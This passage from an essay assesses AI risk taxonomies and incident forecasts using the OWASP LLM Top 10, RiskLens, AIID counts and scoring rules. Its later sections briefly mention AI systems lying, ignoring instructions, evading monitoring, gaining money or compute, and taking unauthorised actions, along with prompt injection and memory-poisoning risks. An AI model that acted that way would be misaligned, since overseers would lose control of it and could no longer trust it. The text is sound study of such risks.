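Rao and colleagues also interpret the gaps differently depending on their direction. Researchers write about social and economic harm much more often than it appears in the incidents, and the paper calls this forward-looking because slow harms rarely make the news. Researchers write about malicious use less often than it appears, and the paper calls this a blind spot. Both judgements may be right, but on this reading no incident count could show that researchers worry too much about a slow harm. To test that, Rao and colleagues would have to say in advance where else the harm should appear, such as in employment statistics.

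Most of the incidents happened before Rao and colleagues collected the cards, so the main comparison does not test foresight. An older set from October 2022 allows a rough test. Malicious use made up about 1% of the risks in those cards, but about a third of the incidents in the AIID for 2023 and 2024 (122 of 364). But the developers were describing the models they had, and much of the later harm came from newer tools. According to MIT, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents.

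### The OWASP Top 10 and 6,639 records

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a Top 10 for applications built on language models. For the 2026 edition, about 29 practitioners rated 20 candidate risks. Lambros and Wilson, two of the project's leaders, then compared the resulting ranking with public records in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*.

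Lambros and Wilson's collection had 6,639 labelled records, with 6,297 from three databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from the AIAAIC Repository. Three language models sorted each record into one of the 20 risks or marked it as out of scope. Lambros and Wilson estimated the error rates partly from 1,200 records that a person had checked, corrected the counts, and ranked the risks by how often they occurred.

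The two rankings barely agreed. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses came to 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be no better than chance or could be moderate. These were the five largest mismatches:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (slipping instructions to a model through text it reads) | 1 | 12 |
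| Poisoning an assistant's long-term memory | 4 | 16 |
| Attacks through the tools a model can use | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 |

Lambros and Wilson offer an explanation for each. Companies defend against prompt injection, so few successful attacks become public. Memory and tool attacks are too new to have left many records. The last two risks rank high in the records because those categories include deepfakes and other harms that do not come from weaknesses in a language model.

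These explanations are plausible, but Lambros and Wilson proposed them after seeing the mismatches, and each one gives a reason to keep the experts' ranking. Some can still be tested. If memory poisoning ranks low only because it is new, its rank should rise as assistants with long-term memory become common. OWASP could publish the rank it expects memory poisoning to have in the 2027 records, then compare it with the actual rank.

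The choice of records strongly affected the result. Vulnerability databases record software flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so about 95% of the "incidents" may have harmed nobody. Lambros and Wilson attribute the 863 records of weaponised language models to a broad definition that includes disinformation and deepfakes. But the AIAAIC Repository supplied only 342 records in total, so at least 521 of the 863 came from vulnerability databases, where deepfake stories should be rare. Many of these records may be in the wrong category.

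Lambros and Wilson describe the 2,394 records marked as out of scope as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as biased hiring tools. But at least 2,052 of them came from vulnerability databases, and many are probably ordinary software flaws that a keyword search for "AI" picked up. A collection with 3,000 records from each type of source could have produced a very different ranking.

Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking robust, because four language models did no better than the original labels and the order of risks in those labels closely matched the order in the records a person had checked. Three of the four models had already helped to sort the records, so the first check was not fully independent. Both checks concern the incident counts, so they cannot show that the experts were right. In the final list, the experts' votes have a weight of 75% and the records 25%.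 That may be sensible for a list meant to warn people about new threats, but it means the records could do little to correct the experts.

### Matching old incidents to new products

Past incidents may also help a company anticipate what could go wrong with a product it has not yet released. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that takes a product description and suggests the most relevant incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. The system compares the product with each incident on eight features, such as technology, industry and intended users, and also compares their descriptions. For a digital wallet, it suggested a case in which users of a chatbot service could see one another's private conversations. A simpler system that compared only the descriptions suggested a dispute over the images used to train an Adobe product.

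Tang and colleagues trained their system on data up to October 2024 and tested it on 150 products from the following twenty months. OpenAI's model GPT-4o rated their system's first suggestion as more relevant than the other system's for 128 of the 150 (85.3%). The rate on earlier products had been 86.2%, so it barely fell even though the technology had changed, with AI agents rising from 1% to 18% of the products.

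However, the test relied on GPT-4o to judge whether the suggested incidents were relevant. GPT-4o had also rated the 50,000 pairs of products and incidents on which Tang and colleagues trained the system, so the system had learned to suggest what GPT-4o considers relevant. One of the paper's authors judged 50 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which supports its ratings of relevance. But nobody checked whether any of the products later caused the kind of harm seen in the suggested incident.

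Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people to plan a risk assessment before and after using the system. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, such as completeness and clarity. The study had no control group, so the plans may have improved simply because participants spent longer on them.

Checking the system's warnings against later harms would be a much harder test. The researchers could record its main warnings for several hundred new products, wait two years, and ask people who had not seen the warnings to collect complaints, lawsuits and incident reports about each product. They should then check whether the warnings for a digital wallet, for example, fit the wallet's problems better than the warnings for a homework app do. If they don't, the warnings are too general to be useful, even if they all came true.

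### A forecast of the AI Incident Database

In November 2025, the team that won a forecasting hackathon run by the AI safety organisations Apart Research and BlueDot Impact published a forecast of how many incidents the AIID would record each year until 2030. This was a stricter test than the ones above because the team gave numbers for years that had not yet happened.

The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for modelling counts. In simplified form, its model for the yearly total was:

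expected incidents = e^(a + b × year + c × years since 2021)

The last term lets growth speed up or slow down after 2021 and is zero for earlier years. The team gave recent years more weight when estimating a, b and c. A second model also used past trends to divide the total among MIT's seven categories. A simulation produced 90% intervals, which should contain the true count nine times out of ten.

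For the backtest, the team forecast 2022, 2023 and 2024 in turn, using only earlier years. It compared the model with a simple baseline, the average of the previous three years scaled up by recent growth:

| Year | Incidents recorded | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
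| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model's average error was much smaller, but the baseline was closer in two of the three years. All of the model's advantage came from 2024, when the baseline did badly because a three-year average lags behind a count that is growing by about half every year. A fairer baseline would assume that last year's growth repeats. For 2024 that gives 149 × 149/98, or about 227, which is off by 12 and almost as good as the model.

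The 90% intervals contained all three years' counts only because the team had adjusted the width of the intervals until they did. Somewhat narrower intervals missed the 2023 count. Even without this adjustment, three years would have been too few to test the intervals, since intervals that contain the true count only 60% of the time would still contain it three years in a row about 22% of the time.

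The intervals for later years may be too narrow, since a forecast should become less certain the further ahead it looks. The team gives the average relative width in the backtest as 1.68. If this means the width divided by the forecast, the intervals for a single year ahead were, on average, wider than the forecast. But the interval for 2030, five years ahead, runs from about 1,250 to 2,500 around a median of 1,902, a relative width of only 0.66.

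The team's headline was that incidents would increase six to eleven times by 2030. It measured this increase from 215 incidents, which it called the 2025 figure, but 215 was the count for 2024. The same interval implies an increase of about four to eight times when measured from the team's own median for 2025.

### How the forecast has done so far

The median forecast for 2025 was 302 incidents, and Stanford HAI later reported 362, so the forecast was 60 too low, an error of 17%. Ten months of the year had passed when the team published, so 2025 was not an especially hard year to forecast. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, notes that the AIID had recorded more incidents by October 2025 than in all of 2024. The model's forecasts had also been too low in each of the three backtest years.

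Repeating the previous year's growth would have done better. How much better depends on the count for 2024, which was 215 in the team's data but 233 in Stanford HAI's:

- with 215, the forecast for 2025 is 215 × 215/149, or about 310;
- with 233, it is 233 × 233/149, or about 364.

The second figure's near-perfect accuracy should count for little because it combines a revised count for 2024, which the team may not have had, with an unrevised count for 2023. The first figure uses the same data as the team did and takes one line of arithmetic, yet it was eight incidents closer to the actual count than the statistical model's forecast.

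The count for 2025 has also kept growing. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, lists new entries every three months in the *AI Incident Roundup*. Of the first 122 entries in the May to July 2026 edition (Atherton, 2026), 37 are about events in 2025. Adding just these to Stanford HAI's figure brings the 2025 count to 399, so the forecast was 97 too low and the "perfect" 364 was 35 too low.

The median forecast for 2026 is 438, and whether it is too high or too low depends on how one counts. Atherton's list for February to April begins with Incident 1362, and on 21 September the AI Incident Database displayed Incident 1697 on its homepage. The database therefore gained at least 336 entries in under eight months, or about 526 a year, which is well above the forecast. But many of these entries describe older events. Only 72 of the 122 entries above (59%) are dated 2026. If the same share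 holds for all 336, the database had about 200 incidents from 2026 by late September and would have about 275 by the end of the year. Later searches will add an unknown number of others, and the team did not specify when to count.

The category forecasts have been less accurate than the forecast of the total. For 2025 the team expected misinformation to rise from 40 incidents to 64, discrimination and toxicity to rise from 26 to 37, and malicious use to fall from 83 to 76. All three forecasts were wrong about the direction of change, since Booth reports that misinformation and discrimination fell while malicious use grew most.

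The team expected malicious use to make up about 27% of incidents in 2026. Atherton does not use MIT's categories, but most scams and political influence operations would probably count as malicious use. Together, these scams and operations made up 90 of the 257 entries added between February and July, or 35%. This again suggests that the forecast was too low, although the entries include events from earlier years.

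### What a good count forecast would have shown

Even if the forecast for 2025 had been exactly right, it would not have supported any theory of why AI causes harm, because the model predicted the yearly total from the date alone, with no information about safeguards, incentives or what AI systems can do. Someone who blames accidents on weak oversight and someone who blames them on commercial pressure could both use the model without changing their theories.

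The yearly total also depends on how much time editors have and where they look. In 2026 Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 political influence operations in the May to July list concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. A forecast of a surge in political manipulation would have appeared correct, largely because one editor chose to search there. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Without the 14 Kosovo entries, malicious use would still make up about 31% of the additions on the rough count above, so that comparison does not depend on them.

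The OECD says that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Much of the rise in its incident count may therefore come from the growth of AI news in general.

Even the labels used to score a forecast can change after it is made. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) announces a plan to relabel the whole AIID with a newer language model and revised instructions. MIT chose the new model after comparing eight models with two human reviewers on ten incidents. The new labels may well be better, but a forecast that 118 incidents in 2026 will involve malicious use could be right under the old labels and wrong under the new ones.

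### A question with a clear answer

Forecasting websites have experience with such problems, because people who compete for accuracy will argue over any ambiguity. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked how many events in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology the OECD's monitor would count from February to May 2026. The question specifies which industry to select on the OECD's chart and which monthly totals to add up once the chart shows data for May. It includes both incidents and hazards, so nobody has to decide whether a near miss counts.

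The possible answers leave no gaps:

| Total for the four months | Crowd's forecast soon after opening |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% |
| 75 to 104 | 7% |
| 105 to 134 | 72.5% |
| 135 to 164 | 18.5% |
| 165 or more | 2% |

The question gives the totals for the same months in 2024 (59) and 2025 (103). If the total grew at the same rate again, it would reach about 180, in a range that the crowd considered very unlikely. The question has a clear rule for settling the result, so anyone can later check whether this extrapolation or the crowd's forecast was closer. But the total will still depend on what journalists cover and how the OECD's software sorts their stories, so it is a count of news stories rather than harms.

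### How to test a framework on next year's incidents

To test a framework on the incidents of 2027, its developers would freeze the codebook before the year begins, as in a test of coder agreement, and deposit a dated copy where they cannot edit it.

The developers would then state a probability for each category in a form that can be scored, such as "There is an 80% chance that fraud will make up a larger share of incidents in 2027 than in 2026." A vague forecast such as "Fraud will remain a serious concern" cannot be wrong. Shares are better than totals because the total in every category rises when the editors record more incidents. But the searches in Kosovo also changed the shares, so it would be better still to use a source compiled by searching the same places in the same way every year.

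The forecast also needs a named source and a cutoff date. One possible rule is to count every incident that the AIID dates to 2027 and publishes by 30 June 2028. Independent coders who do not know the forecasts would assign categories from the frozen codebook and code the 2026 incidents the same way for comparison. The database saves weekly copies, so anyone could repeat the count later.

The test also needs forecasts made without the framework, since a good score may only mean that the questions were easy. One baseline is a simple calculation, such as extending each category's latest trend. Another is a group of forecasters who don't have the framework. The organisers could recruit 60 people, give them all the same past data, and give the framework to 30 chosen at random. If the two groups score equally well, the framework did not improve the forecasts, however accurate they were.

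Finally, somebody has to score the forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here is an example with four invented questions:

| Will this category's share rise? | Without the framework | With the framework | Result | Score without | Score with |
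|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 60% | 80% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Privacy | 50% | 30% | No | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Robots and vehicles | 50% | 70% | No | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| AI agents | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The group with the framework did slightly better, but four questions are too few to show that the framework helped. If the share for AI agents had fallen, the averages would have been 0.29 without the framework and 0.36 with it, and the framework would have appeared to make the forecasts worse. If the differences between the two groups keep varying this much, it would take about 150 independent questions to show that an advantage of this size was not luck. Seven categories a year will not provide that many questions, so the developers would also need questions about particular industries, countries or companies.

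The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters can expect their best (lowest) score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.21. Saying 100% to sound confident raises the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% to be safe raises it to 0.25. Counting how often a forecaster was "right" does not have this property, because forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same credit when the event happens.

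The ranked probability score works better than the Brier score for ordered ranges, such as those in the healthcare question. If the true total is 106, it penalises a forecaster who was sure of 75 to 104 less than one who was sure of 165 or more, whereas the Brier score penalises both equally.

Such a test would show whether a framework helps people predict which kinds of incident get reported. Testing its causal claims requires predictions about differences between companies or products. If one claim is that rushed releases cause harm, the framework's developers could publish ratings of how rushed 100 new products were and predict which will cause more harm per user. A general rise in news coverage would affect rushed and careful releases alike, so it could not create the predicted difference by itself. But famous companies attract more coverage, so the researchers would need to compare products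 that are about equally well known.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

These tests don't work directly for the disasters that worry many people most. Suppose one framework implies a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year and another implies 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would shift the odds towards the second framework by a factor of only about 1.1. It would take about 200 years without one to shift them by a factor of 6.

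A catastrophe would shift the odds towards the first framework by a factor of 10, but the two forecasts' Brier scores would barely differ, at 0.98 and 0.998. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It would be 4.6 for the first forecast and 6.9 for the second. The logarithmic score is usually the better choice for rare events, although a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty.

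Frameworks that make different predictions about catastrophe often make different predictions about more common events too, and these can be tested much sooner. One such event is a cyberattack in which AI does some of the work autonomously or semi-autonomously. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of reported cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, records this in none of 27 attacks in 2024, 13 of 80 in 2025 (16%), and 79 of 177 in 2026 up to 17 November (45%). A framework that treats growing autonomy as the main danger should yield a forecast of the share for 2027. The list counts only published reports, and autonomous attacks may be more likely to be reported, so the true share could be lower.

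Loss of control is harder to track. The Loss of Control Observatory collects reports of AI systems that lie, ignore instructions or escape their users' control. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). As with other incident totals, heavier use or more reporting could explain part of the rise, so a forecast of the monthly total would not cleanly test whether AI systems are becoming harder to control.

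Legally required incident reports may eventually provide better data. Sidhu and colleagues note that California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, a category that includes some cases of a model deceiving its developer. If the state published yearly totals in enough detail, forecasters could use them to resolve forecasting questions about deception.

Researchers can also use a framework to predict several steps on the way to a catastrophe, such as how often models will try to evade monitoring, what share of these attempts will go unnoticed for a week, and in what share of those cases the model will gain access to money or computers. The earlier steps may happen often enough for researchers to score the predictions within a year or two. Later steps will be too rare, and two frameworks can give the same predictions for every step that researchers can observe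 but different predictions for the last one. Accurate predictions of the early steps therefore support the part of a framework that describes them, but only indirectly support its estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

Near misses can test a safeguard quickly if researchers can compare companies that use it with similar ones that do not. If both groups use agents equally, but the agents take 200 unauthorised actions in one group and 100 in the other, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. But a company that takes safety seriously may also look harder for near misses and report more of them, which could make a good safeguard appear harmful. Automated monitoring reduces this problem but does not remove it. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

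Researchers can estimate how many near misses each company overlooks by secretly staging some in its test systems. If the staff report 10 of 20 staged near misses, they are catching about half. If they also reported 60 real near misses in the same period, the company probably had about 120, provided that the staged ones were as easy to notice as the real ones.
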